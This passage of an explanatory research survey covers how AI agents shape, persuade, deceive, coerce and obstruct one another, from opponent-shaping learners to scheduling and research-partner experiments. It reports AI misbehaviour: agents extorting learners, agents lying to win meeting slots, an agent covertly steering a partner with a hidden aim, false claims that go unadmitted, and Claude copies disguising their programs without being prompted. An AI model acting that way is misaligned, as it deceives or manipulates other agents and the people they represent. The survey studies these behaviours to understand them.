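where η is the size of its steps. A naive agent 1 would increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). An agent that uses the new method, called LOLA, instead increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its reward after agent 2 has learned from the encounter. If the step is small, this is approximately

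V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ × ∂V₁/∂θ₂.

Agent 1 can't set Δθ₂ directly, but Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, because agent 1's policy affects what agent 2 finds rewarding. Differentiating with respect to θ₁, while treating ∂V₁/∂θ₂ as fixed, as Foerster and colleagues do, gives the direction in which a LOLA agent changes its policy:

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂.

The first term is naive learning. The second has three factors: how fast agent 2 learns, how much agent 1 gains when agent 2's policy changes, and how much a change in agent 1's policy alters the direction of agent 2's learning.

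A small example shows how this produces reciprocity. Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability c in every round of a long prisoner's dilemma. Agent 1 cooperates with probability r if agent 2 cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defects, so r measures how strongly it reciprocates. With the usual payoffs, the average rewards per round are

V₁ = 1 + 4c − rc − rc² and V₂ = 1 + 4rc − c − rc².

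When r and c are both 0.5, ∂V₁/∂r = −c − c² = −0.75. Agent 1 loses points by rewarding its partner, so a naive agent 1 reciprocates less and less. At this value of c, ∂V₂/∂c = 3r − 1, so agent 2 learns to cooperate more if r is above one third and less if r is below it. Once a naive agent 1 has lowered r below one third, agent 2 learns to defect, and both end up with 1 point a round.

A LOLA agent also counts the second term. Agent 1 gains 3 points per unit increase in c, and a unit increase in r raises the slope of agent 2's reward by 3, so the extra term is η × 3 × 3 = 9η. If η is 0.2, the term is 1.8, which outweighs the −0.75. Agent 1 therefore reciprocates more, and agent 2 learns to cooperate because cooperating now increases its reward. Agent 1 does this only to increase its own reward.

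In Foerster and colleagues' experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both agents could base their choices on the previous round. Pairs of naive learners usually learned to defect, while pairs of LOLA agents learned something close to tit-for-tat. In a tournament of learning methods, LOLA got the highest average reward. Switching from naive learning to LOLA increased an agent's reward whichever method the other agent used, and a method that tried to anticipate LOLA's own learning brought no further increase. Foerster and colleagues took this as a sign that two LOLA agents are in equilibrium, at least among learning rules that follow the local slope of the reward.

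### What LOLA has to know

A basic LOLA agent needs the other agent's policy parameters, rewards and learning rule. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimated the other agent's policy from its behaviour, and it still learned to cooperate. But that version assumed a learning rule for the other agent, and a company negotiating with a rival's agent would have to guess that rule.

LOLA also looks only one step ahead. In the example, 9η exceeds 0.75 only if η is above about 0.083. If agent 2 learns more slowly than that, the gain from one step of its learning is too small to make up for the loss from reciprocating, although the gain from many steps might be enough.

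The third problem appears when both agents use LOLA, because each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) describes the result as "arrogant" behaviour, in which each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. It adds that LOLA can move agents away from stable points where they should stay. Meulemans and colleagues point out that later shaping methods often make the same hidden assumption that the other agent is naive, and they designed their embedded agents to avoid it.

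### Learning to shape over many steps

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) avoids the derivatives. Its method, M-FOS, treats shaping as a second game played on top of the first. In each move of the second game, M-FOS chooses a policy for a whole episode of the first. The opponent then updates its own policy by any method, and M-FOS chooses again. M-FOS learns by trial and error which sequences of policies bring the highest total reward over the whole series, which covered 100 episodes in the simple games. It can therefore accept a poor result now if this leads the opponent to learn something that raises M-FOS's reward later.

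M-FOS needs information about how the opponent's behaviour changes, but not about how the opponent learns. In the simplest games, though, Lu and colleagues gave it the opponent's policy parameters. For more complex games, they used a version whose only input is past play.

In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS learned on its own to extort naive learners. It also learned to exploit LOLA agents, which weakens the earlier claim that two LOLA agents are in equilibrium. That claim covered only rivals that follow the local gradient, whereas M-FOS can plan over a much longer period.

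Two M-FOS agents that train together can learn to reciprocate, but the outcome is unstable and depends heavily on where they start. Lu and colleagues therefore first paired each agent only with naive learners, then gradually replaced the learners with the other M-FOS agent. With this schedule, the pair scored higher than two LOLA agents did. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) later simplified the design by merging the two levels into one network, whose memory carries over from one episode to the next.

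*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) groups Advantage Alignment, a method from 2024, with LOLA because both model the other agent's update explicitly. It groups learning-aware policy gradients, from 2025, with M-FOS because both extend the agent's planning over several of the other agent's updates. The work on learning-aware policy gradients also offers an explanation of why shapers come to cooperate. An agent does best against a naive learner by extorting it, so training against naive learners teaches the agent to extort. When two agents trained this way meet, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and both learn to do so. On this account, a population needs both naive learners and shapers, since without naive learners nothing moves the shapers away from mutual defection.

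### Shaping between language models

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) report what they describe as the first test of shaping between language-model agents. Both agents were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, and each chose its actions by answering with a single token. Reinforcement learning adjusted a small set of added weights in each copy.

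The naive learner saw only the previous round and updated its weights after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper updated its weights only after a trial of five episodes, to maximise its total reward over the trial. It also saw a running count of each outcome since the trial began, so it could indirectly observe how the other agent was changing. Garcia Segura and colleagues called this method ShapeLLM. The table gives average points per round after training.

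| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

A lone defector in this prisoner's dilemma got 4 points instead of 5, so the shaper's 3.96 means it nearly always defected while its opponent nearly always cooperated. During training, the shaper cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady so that the opponent kept cooperating, and finally reduced it further. It did about as well when the opponent initially cooperated 75%, 50% or 25% of the time.

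This goes well beyond extortion as Press and Dyson described it. With these payoffs, an extorter can never average more than about 3.67, because it must leave its opponent some reason to cooperate. The naive model here got 0.10, though always defecting would have earned it at least 1. In matching pennies, it lost almost every round, though choosing at random would have held its average loss to zero. The naive model was therefore learning badly. A likely reason is that a learner that almost always cooperates rarely tries defecting, so it gets little evidence that defecting would score higher. The result may be due as much to this weakness as to the shaper's skill, and a learner that explored more would probably be harder to exploit.

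In chicken, the shaper can win even if its opponent makes no mistake. Two drivers head towards each other. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1. If both go straight, each loses 5. When two naive models trained together, either could end up as the one that swerves. The shaper quickly learned to go straight almost every time, which made swerving the better choice for its opponent. The shaper won in the same way as an agent that commits first to a demand, except that its opponent learned of the commitment from experience.

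Shaping could also help both sides. In the stag hunt, 90% of the naive pairs settled on hunting hare, while every pair with a shaper learned to hunt stag. The shapers didn't have to care about their partners, because stag was the best outcome for both. In the last game, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, so it no longer gained by defecting against a cooperator. It then taught the naive learner to cooperate. This shows that a shaper with cooperative goals can teach a selfish partner to cooperate, but it doesn't suggest that a selfish shaper would do so. A shaper rewarded with the sum of both players' points, however, would do best to cooperate unconditionally, and the other agent would then do best to defect.

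To check whether the extra information alone explained the shaper's success, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a similar count that restarted with each episode. In the prisoner's dilemma, both still ended at 1 point. In chicken, the agent with the count scored 2.60 to the other's 1.38, but when the researchers changed the words that stood for the other agent's actions, it scored 1.00 to the other's 3.00. The models' initial preferences between words had produced its earlier lead.

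These experiments used one model with about 2 billion parameters, games with two actions, and no conversation. The main experiments paired each shaper with a naive learner, so they do not show whether two language-model shapers would push each other towards cooperation, as two M-FOS agents did.

### Cooperation learned from varied partners

Weis and colleagues tested whether in-context learning, in which a model adapts during a game without changing its weights, could replace the naive learners used in earlier work. They trained small recurrent networks, much simpler than language models, on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed policy whose chances of cooperating after each outcome were drawn at random. The agents had to work out which kind of opponent they faced from its moves.

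Agents trained in this way learned to cooperate with one another under both of the learning algorithms that Weis and colleagues tried, neither of which had a special mechanism for shaping. Without the fixed policies in training, the agents learned to defect. They also learned to defect if they received a description of their opponent at the start of each game, because they then had no need to learn how to adapt during the game.

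Weis and colleagues then took the process apart.

1. They trained an agent only against the fixed policies. It learned to identify its opponent during a game and switch to the best response.
2. They froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by behaving in ways that made cooperation look like the best response.
3. They let two of the new agents, both trained to extort, learn against each other. Each drew the other into cooperating more within a game, and changes to their weights then reinforced this across games.

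Two of Press and Dyson's extorters playing each other would end up defecting forever, because neither changes its rule. The learning agents kept adapting, so each could still influence the other. They may also have had something to gain by giving up extortion. Mutual cooperation earned each agent 1 point a round in this version of the game, and the extorter trained with one of the two algorithms got only about 0.9 from its victim. The extorter trained with the other algorithm got about 1.25, so it had less reason to stop. Pairs of agents trained with that second algorithm did start to cooperate, but some later fell back into mutual defection.

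Weis and colleagues argue that large language models already adapt in context and train on varied data, so ordinary training with varied partners could lead them to cooperate too. That is a large extrapolation from networks with 128 hidden units. All the games also had exactly 100 rounds, though the researchers say their networks were small enough that the game could be treated as endless. A more capable agent could count the rounds and defect in the last ones.

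### Agents with fixed weights and a changing memory

Most language-model agents in use don't update their weights after each conversation. Such an agent has no learning step for LOLA to anticipate, and ShapeLLM's naive learner, which retrained after every 20 rounds, is a poor model of it. But many agents read a record of earlier dealings before they act. If a purchasing agent has noted that a supplier never lowers its price, the agent may stop asking. The supplier has then changed the agent's future behaviour without changing its weights.

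The closest evidence on this question is the second step of Weis and colleagues' analysis, where one agent learned to extort another whose weights were fixed. The victim changed its behaviour only in response to the game so far. None of these experiments tested a language-model agent that keeps a memory from one encounter to the next.

A language model may be a harder target than that network because it often adapts poorly. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, played close to tit-for-tat in Affonso's tests. If it played the same way against the extorter described above, it would average about 1.1 points and the extorter only about 1.3, far less than the extorter would get by cooperating. A model that adapted fully would get 1.91, but the extorter would then get 3.73, which would give other agents a reason to try extortion.

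The developer of a widely used model makes this choice for every copy of the model at once. If every copy refuses unfair splits, each gets a lower payoff against a fixed extorter, but people have little reason to deploy an extorter. An individual user would still prefer an agent that accepts the 1.91.

Fixed weights also give an attacker an advantage. Anyone with access to the model can practise on it privately for as long as they like, and every copy with an empty memory and the same instructions starts from the same policy. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a separate shaper for each opponent, so we don't know whether a shaper trained on one copy would succeed with another that has different instructions and history.

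A model's weights can also change later. Garcia Segura and colleagues raise the possibility that developers will train models on data from their interactions with other agents. A single partner would usually supply only a tiny share of that data and might wait months for the new version, so it would have little reason to accept losses now to shape that version. A company whose agents dealt with the same model millions of times would have much more influence over what the next version learned.

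## How do AI agents persuade, deceive and threaten one another?

A shaper needs many encounters because its target learns only from results, but an agent that can send messages may change another agent's choice before the first move. In the stag hunt, an agent that estimates a 0.5 chance that its partner will hunt stag prefers the certain 3 points from hunting hare. If the partner wants the agent to hunt stag, it can raise that estimate or make the hare worth less.

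Kamenica (2019) similarly distinguishes incentives, such as payments and threats, from persuasion, which influences behaviour by providing information. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides influence between AI agents into three kinds.

- Persuasion gives the target information, arguments or framings that it takes into its own reasoning. If the partner shows a genuine record of hunting stag nine times out of ten, the agent may raise its estimate to 0.9 and expect 3.6 points from the stag.
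- Deception gives the target false premises. An invented record would have the same effect on an agent that believed it.
- Coercion threatens and imposes costs. If the partner will take 2 points from an agent that hunts hare, the hare is worth only 1, and the stag is better whenever its probability is above 0.25.

A threat's effect also depends on whether the agent believes it. If the agent thinks its partner will carry out the threat with probability t, hunting hare is worth 3 − 2t. When the partner has a 0.5 chance of hunting stag, the threat works only if t is above 0.5. The agent has some reason to doubt the threat, since punishing it usually lowers the partner's own payoff and comes too late to change that hunt.

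### When influence counts as manipulation

Researchers disagree about which kinds of influence are manipulation. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues found that definitions depend on four concepts: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The last three cause most of the difficulty in defining manipulation.

A definition that requires intent excludes side effects, such as the rising prices set by the textbook bots. But the definition is hard to apply to a trained system if nobody can find a plan inside the system.

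Manipulation is covert, unlike an open threat, which works only if the target knows about it. But nearly every negotiator hides something. A buying agent that keeps its user's highest price secret is behaving normally, so a workable definition of manipulation has to specify what an agent must not hide, perhaps the purpose of its influence.

The most disputed part of the definition of manipulation is whether it requires harm. Suppose a hunter falsely claims to be after the stag already, then joins the partner who believed it. The partner gets 4 points instead of 3 and nobody is worse off, but the partner made its choice because of a lie. People who object to the lie itself will not want the definition to require harm, but without that requirement, a good deal of well-meant influence counts as manipulation.

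Smith and colleagues use "manipulation" more narrowly, to mean exploiting biases in a target's reasoning, and treat it as one form of persuasion. Their three main categories classify influence by how it works, which is easier to measure than whether it is acceptable. A truthful argument with a hidden purpose therefore counts as persuasion in their study.

### Steering a rational agent with true information

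An agent can steer another without lying, even if the other is perfectly rational and knows what the first is doing. Suppose a seller's product is good with probability 0.3. The seller gets 1 for a sale, and the buyer gets 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a mistake, so the buyer will buy only if it is at least 50% confident that the product is good. With no further information, the buyer never buys. If the seller always reveals the product's quality, the buyer buys 30% of the time.

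The seller can double that by committing in advance to a test that every good product and 3 in 7 bad products pass. The seller must publish the result. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the same numbers in an example with a prosecutor and a judge. The table shows what happens to 100 of the seller's products.

| Product | Passes the test | Fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 30 | 0 |
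| Bad | 30 | 40 |

Half the products that pass are good, so after a pass the buyer is exactly 50% confident that the product is good, and it buys. The theory assumes that an indifferent buyer does what the seller wants, but letting slightly fewer bad products pass would remove the tie with almost no loss of sales. The buyer therefore buys 60% of the time, although it knows that 70% of products are bad and that the seller chose the test to maximise sales.

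No test can do better, because a Bayesian buyer's confidence may rise or fall after a result, but it must on average equal the prior of 0.3. If the buyer reaches a confidence of at least 0.5 in a share s of cases, then 0.5s can't exceed 0.3, so s is at most 0.6. In general, if the prior p is below the confidence t that the buyer needs, the seller can sell with probability p/t.

Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same limit on a graph of the seller's payoff against the buyer's confidence. The payoff is 0 when confidence is below 0.5 and 1 when it is 0.5 or above. A straight line from 0 at no confidence to 1 at 0.5 has a height of 0.6 at the buyer's prior of 0.3, and that is the most any test can earn the seller. The seller gains from the test because a bad result doesn't lose it a sale, as the buyer wasn't going to buy anyway. If the prior were 0.6, the buyer would buy without a report, and the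 seller would do best to reveal nothing.

This test doesn't help the buyer make better decisions. Without the test, the buyer refuses every product and is right 70 times in 100. With it, the buyer is right about the 40 products that fail and half of the 60 that pass, which is also 70. As in the race to commit, whoever can credibly commit first has the advantage. If the buyer could convince the seller that it won't buy below 90% confidence, the seller would have to use a test that only 1 in 21 bad products passes, and the buyer would be right about 97 times in 100.

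The seller's ability to persuade depends on its commitment to publish. If the seller could look at the product first and then say whatever it liked, it would recommend every product, and the buyer would ignore the recommendation. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the seller can't distort or conceal a result. An agent that ran ten tests and reported only the best result would break that assumption, even if every sentence it wrote was true. A seller whose code the buyer can read might be able to make the commitment, because the buyer could check that the code publishes every result.

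Language models complicate persuasion theory because they can phrase a message in endless ways, while the classic solutions assume a short list of signals. In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), both sender and receiver are language models, and the method searches for better prompts for each instead of better signals. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses the theory to build a benchmark for changing opinions. It also describes a version of the problem in which the facts change over time. In that version, a sender may do best to withhold news until the receiver's belief reaches a threshold and then release it at random, which keeps the receiver acting as the sender wants for longer.

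*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) doesn't require the persuader to commit in advance to how it selects what it reveals. The persuader explains this during the conversation instead. That is closer to how agents would talk in practice, but the listener has to believe the explanation, and a seller that would lie about a product could also lie about how the product was tested.

### Diplomacy and hidden-role games

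Researchers first studied these skills in games. In 2022, Meta presented Cicero, an agent that played the board game Diplomacy against people. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Cicero predicted the other players' moves, planned its own, and used a language model to write messages that fitted the plan. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

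Meta tried to make Cicero honest, so that its messages would match what it intended when it sent them. Cicero could still change its plan later and break a promise. But a change of plan does not explain a worse case that Park and colleagues (2024) described, in which Cicero agreed with Germany to attack England and then promised to protect England.

Later studies used social deduction games such as Werewolf, in which players with secret roles have to mislead the others. Smith and colleagues cite several of these studies, including one from 2025 that classified language models' lies as omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication. Because lying is part of the game, the results can show that a model is able to deceive, but they show little about whether it would do so in an ordinary task such as booking a meeting.

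### Two assistants book a meeting

In one of Smith and colleagues' own tests, two AI assistants try to book a meeting between two team leads in the same organisation, neither of whom has authority over the other. Each assistant sees only its own user's calendar. Each user's preferred hour clashes with something in the other's calendar, and only one of the eight possible hours is acceptable to both.

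One assistant, the influencer, scores 1 if the meeting is set for its user's preferred hour, 0.5 for an acceptable hour, and 0 for an inconvenient hour or no meeting. Smith and colleagues tested six models as influencers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and three as targets. Each row of the table covers at least about 2,000 runs.

| Influencer's instructions | Won its preferred hour | Acceptable hour | No deal | Mean score |
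|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly | 2.7% | 96.8% | 0% | 0.51 |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 28.7% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 16.9% | 13.4% | 0.78 |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 1.8% | 44.7% | 0.54 |

Fair negotiators nearly always found the compromise. Persuaders won their preferred hour far more often, but both users lost when there was no deal, and persuaders failed to reach one so often that they scored no better overall. Only deception produced a large gain, and most of it came from the other user, who had to give up an hour that was already booked.

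The prompts for persuasion and deception also told the influencer to hold out for its preferred hour unless the situation really changed. The fair negotiators had no such instruction, so it accounts for some of the difference between them and the persuaders. Persuasion and deception can be compared more directly because both prompts included it. Permission to say untrue things raised the mean score from 0.51 to 0.78 and reduced the share of failed deals by more than half.

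That comparison measures the effect of the permission, which may differ from the effect of lying. A language model graded the deception runs for false claims. Influencers beat the fair negotiators by at least as much in the runs where the grader found no false claims as in the runs where it found any. The grader counted a claim as false only if the calendars, the requests or the record of the negotiation contradicted it, so it would have missed an invented urgent reason that none of them contradicted. Smith and colleagues therefore don't attribute the gain to detectable lies.

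### The target decides whether holding out pays

An influencer that refuses to compromise scores 1 if the target gives in and 0 if it doesn't, compared with 0.5 for a compromise. Holding out to the end therefore gives a higher average score only if the target gives in more than half the time. The three targets differed in whether they gave in that often.

| Target | Gave in to persuasion | Gave in to deception | Gave in to coercion |
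|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 53% | 13% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 47% | 82% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62% | 84% | 73% |

Sonnet 4.6 offered the compromise in 94% of the persuasion runs, but the influencers usually rejected it, and 62% of these negotiations ended without a meeting. Influencers averaged about 0.2 against Sonnet, when accepting would have earned them 0.5. They failed to adapt to a partner that had plainly shown it would compromise but concede nothing more. This resembles the functional failures in the prediction experiments, though here the instruction to hold out may largely explain the failure.

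The coercion results aren't directly comparable with the others. Smith and colleagues mistakenly stopped these runs after 8 messages instead of 12, and every failed negotiation was one they had cut off at that point. The prompt also barred the influencer from conceding or arguing its case. The influencer could file a critical review of the other team lead or report the other assistant for misconduct, and the target would learn of it.

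Refusing to concede seems to have mattered more than threats. The two Claude models almost never threatened anyone, yet with the coercion prompt they raised their scores against Gemma and GPT-5.4 mini by 0.33 to 0.43, about as much as some models that did threaten. Grok 4.20 scored 0.22 lower than a fair negotiator against both targets. Across all the models, runs with threats or punishments scored lower than fair negotiation, and runs with repeated punishments scored lowest. This doesn't prove that punishment backfires, because an influencer may punish because it is already losing, but nothing in the scheduling results suggests that punishment helps.

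### A research partner with a hidden aim

In the second test, two agents worked on weak-to-strong generalisation, the problem of how a strong model can learn well from a weaker model's labels. They shared files, a leaderboard and a forum, but could not message each other directly. Each started with its own line of research. In the treatment runs, one agent, the influencer, also had the secret aim of moving its partner from the partner's assigned direction to one the influencer had been given. It had to stick to real facts and results and was not allowed to reveal what it was doing.

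A language model later read the partner's work and rated its change of direction on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 or more counted as a change. The hidden aim led to an average increase of 21 percentage points in the share of partners that changed direction. The increase was statistically significant in 12 of the 23 model pairings that Smith and colleagues counted, and no pairing showed a significant decrease.

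Influencers varied widely around this average. When the partner was Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 raised the rate by 67 points and another copy of Sonnet 4.6 raised it by 62. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini had little or no effect. In a pilot with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, the partner also changed direction more often in longer runs. It did so in 20% of runs with 8 working sessions, split between the two agents, and in 64% of runs with 16. The 20% figure comes from only 15 runs.

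Smith and colleagues report that fabrication was rare in this test, and a researcher who changes direction after reading good evidence has done nothing wrong. But the research partner didn't know that the influencer was choosing its posts to change the partner's direction, so it had no reason to read them more sceptically than any colleague's. The buyer in the persuasion model, by contrast, knows that the seller chose the test to make sales, and allows for it. If manipulation is defined by hidden purpose, the influencer manipulated its partner almost entirely with true statements, and a program that checked each post for accuracy would have found few errors.

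In a further set of tests, one agent reviewed another's flawed proposals. Prompts to persuade, deceive or coerce all increased approvals on average, and deception had the largest effect.

### How well agents detect a liar

As a target in the scheduling test, Sonnet 4.6 almost always resisted persuasion and usually resisted coercion, but it gave up its hour in more than half of the deception runs. Resisting pressure evidently does little to protect a model against false information. Anthropic tested vulnerability to false information separately, with a listener that had to work out for itself that one of its sources was lying.

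The listener made ten to fifteen decisions about a world it couldn't see, such as which of two routes to take. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of that world. One of them lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decisions, and nobody warned the listener that any scout might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

Suppose route A really allows 40 km/h and route B 45. Two honest scouts report 40 for route A and the liar reports 70. A listener that averages the three reports gets 50 and chooses route A, the slower road. If it notices that one scout keeps disagreeing with two others, it can drop that scout's reports and choose route B. Anthropic used both policies as benchmarks. The first trusts every scout, and the second ignores the liar as soon as two other scouts have contradicted it.

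Newer Claude models generally did better. As the liar lied more often, the accuracy of Mythos 5, one of the newest, stayed near 0.85, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62. The ranking was the same in four scenarios. The comparison covers only Claude models, so it can't show whether other companies' models have improved in the same way.

This liar is also easy to catch, because it doesn't choose when to lie and it lies about things that other scouts can see. Smith and colleagues list identifying what a target can't check among the skills that deception requires. A more capable liar could report honestly on nine minor decisions and lie on the tenth, about a road that no other scout had visited. Ignoring sources that have been caught in a contradiction wouldn't protect against that lie.

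Making agents more suspicious in general would create a different problem. An agent that learned to dismiss lone dissenters would do better on the scout test, where the source that disagrees with the rest is the liar, but worse on the hidden-profile task, where the one agent that disagrees may hold the fact that decides the question. Anthropic concludes that no single level of trust can fix both problems.

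Whether to act on a warning also depends on what is at stake. Suppose ignoring a true warning does ten times as much harm as acting on a false one. If the source is honest with probability h, acting is better when 10h > 1 − h, which means h is above about 9%. If acting on a false warning does ten times as much harm as ignoring a true one, h has to be above about 91%. So a listener should act on a dubious scout's warning that a bridge is out, but ignore the same scout's advice to wire money.

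People have help making these judgements. Anthropic points out that reputation discourages lying, and that courts give less weight to testimony from interested parties and protect lone witnesses. Agents mostly lack such arrangements. An agent that starts every job with an empty memory has no reputation to lose, and its partners can't look up how it treated its previous partner.

### What agents do without being told to deceive

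Smith and colleagues told their influencers what to do, so their results show how well models can persuade, deceive and coerce on request, not whether they would do so unprompted. They also supplied the leverage for coercion, so the study doesn't test whether an agent could obtain it. The fair negotiators' behaviour doesn't show what models do unprompted either, because their prompt told them to represent their users' preferences accurately. The researchers also didn't control for the possibility that models recognised they were being tested.

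The persuasion prompts come closer to showing what models do on their own initiative. In the reviewer tests, they told the influencer to do whatever it took to win approval, but not to invent facts. Even so, 57% of these runs contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% of the control runs, in which the influencer only had to present the proposal. Part of the difference is due to conversation length, since the control runs stopped at the first decision. The rest suggests that a strong enough instruction to win can override an instruction to be truthful. The false claims also mean that the persuasion results in these tests don't measure honest persuasion.

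After each run, the researchers asked the influencer whether it had said anything it believed to be false. In 18% of the persuasion runs, it had made a false claim and admitted to saying something untrue. In another 38%, it had made a false claim but didn't admit it. The unadmitted claims could be mistakes, or the influencer could have lied again when asked. Asking agents whether they lied is a poor way to compare models, because some models admit it much more often than others. When models had made false claims under the deception prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged them 18% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro every time.

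Models also differed in what they would agree to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of the coercion runs in the reviewer tests. That figure may be somewhat too high, because human annotators often disagreed with the grader about what counted as a refusal, but the threat counts also suggest that models differed in willingness. Across the reviewer and scheduling tests, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 threatened their targets in 21 of 4,461 coercion runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 did so in nearly every coercion run of the reviewer tests. An average over models therefore reflects both ability and willingness, and a company that trains its model to refuse to make threats can change the result without making the model less capable.

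A model that refuses to threaten other agents may still manipulate them in other ways. Sonnet 4.6 almost never made threats, but it was among the most effective models at steering a research partner toward a hidden aim. A developer could reasonably train a model never to threaten, but not to stop persuading, because agents also need persuasion to correct one another's mistakes.

There is much less evidence of deception that nobody requested. Smith and colleagues mention earlier studies in which models resorted to blackmail in hypothetical situations or made threats in simulated crises. The clearest case between AI agents comes from Anthropic, which gave several copies of one Claude model contradictory tasks on the same software and did not tell them about one another. Some agents disguised their programs as a rival's so that the rival's software would leave them alone. This deception was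 strategic, because a disguise is useful only for its effect on whoever sees it. The agents had not been prompted to deceive, only to finish their tasks, which other agents were undoing.

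## When do AI agents obstruct one another, and how do such conflicts end?

The Claude agents with contradictory tasks obstructed one another. AI agents may do this for three reasons. Their goals may be directly opposed, as in matching pennies. They may compete for a limited resource, such as computing time, even though neither minds what the other does with it. Or one agent may wrongly believe that another is hostile and act to protect itself.

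The reason for a conflict affects how it can end. Agents with directly opposed goals have nothing to trade, so their conflict lasts until one wins or someone outside settles it. Agents that compete for a resource can divide it or take turns, though the agents that flooded a shared job queue did neither. A conflict based on a false belief that the other agent is hostile can end as soon as the agents learn the truth. But the belief can also become true, because an agent under attack has a good reason to fight back.

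### How fear can start a fight

Suppose two agents work on the same server, and each can lock the other out, with the utilities below.

| Shared server | Other leaves it alone | Other locks it out |
|---|---|---|
| **Leave the other alone** | 10, 10 | 0, 9 |
| **Lock the other out** | 9, 0 | 3, 3 |

Each agent does best when neither attacks. If the other agent attacks with probability q, leaving it alone has an expected payoff of 10(1 − q), and attacking it has an expected payoff of 9(1 − q) + 3q, or 9 − 6q. Attacking is therefore better when q is above 0.25.

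Now suppose each agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is hostile and will attack regardless. If peaceful agents never attacked, leaving the other alone would be worth 9 and attacking 8.4, so both would keep the peace. But each agent knows that the other has the same worry. If each thinks that even a peaceful agent has a 20% chance of attacking out of fear, the chance that the other attacks, q, rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. Leaving the other alone is now worth 7.2 and attacking 7.32, so two peaceful agents attack each other and get 3 each.

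Besides trust, backups can prevent conflict. If backups let a locked-out agent save work worth 2 points, attacking is the better choice only when q is above 0.5, so neither agent attacks when q is 0.28.

### Beating a stronger agent through its weak spots

When goals really are opposed, an agent can beat a rival without being better at the task. An equilibrium policy would protect the rival, but trained agents only approximate one. The matcher that favoured heads in matching pennies, for example, would break even against a random opponent and lose only to one that exploited the habit. An adversarial policy is one designed to make a particular opponent play badly.

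Gleave and colleagues (2020) explored adversarial policies in a contest between simulated humanoids. The agents they attacked performed below human level, so the agents' weakness might have come from limited ability, as Tseng, McLean and colleagues point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. Their adversary won more than 97% of its games, although it played so badly that human amateurs could beat it.

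The adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. While searching for a move, it ran KataGo's own network to predict the replies, which gave it an unusually good opponent model without access to the network's weights. It learned to exploit a specific error in which KataGo would build a ring-shaped group of stones and fail to detect that the adversary was about to capture it. Human experts learned to use the same attack without a computer's help, and novices can easily learn to defend against it.

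Because the attack is so simple, Tseng and colleagues expected that a superhuman program could learn to resist it. They tested three defences by training new adversaries against each.

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the known attacks to the program's training. The improved program never lost to the original adversary. But a new one, using a larger ring, won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when that version searched very deeply before each move.
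- Tseng and colleagues then trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers. The last attacker still won 42% of its games at the same search depth, after using about a quarter as much computing power in training as the defender.
- They also built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the original design was at fault. An adversary won 78% of its games against it.

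The defences made attacks harder. One adversary, trained with less than 5% of the nine-round defender's computing power, won 81% of its games when the defender searched briefly but only 4% when it searched eight times as much. But most successful attacks were variations on the ring, so the programs had learned to resist particular versions of it without learning the general idea that a beginner picks up. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore such positions.

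Later work hasn't removed the problem. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied attacks in settings with more than two parties and found that simple retraining defended poorly against them. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences against 432 variants of a learned attack on single agents that weren't competing with a rival. The variants that most damaged one defence were mostly different from those that most damaged another, so testing any defence against a fixed set of attackers can make it look safer than it is.

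An attack that doesn't change is easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger variety of attacks, or letting the defender keep learning while an adversary looks for weaknesses. None of these experiments involved an attack on a language-model agent.

### Three copies with incompatible instructions

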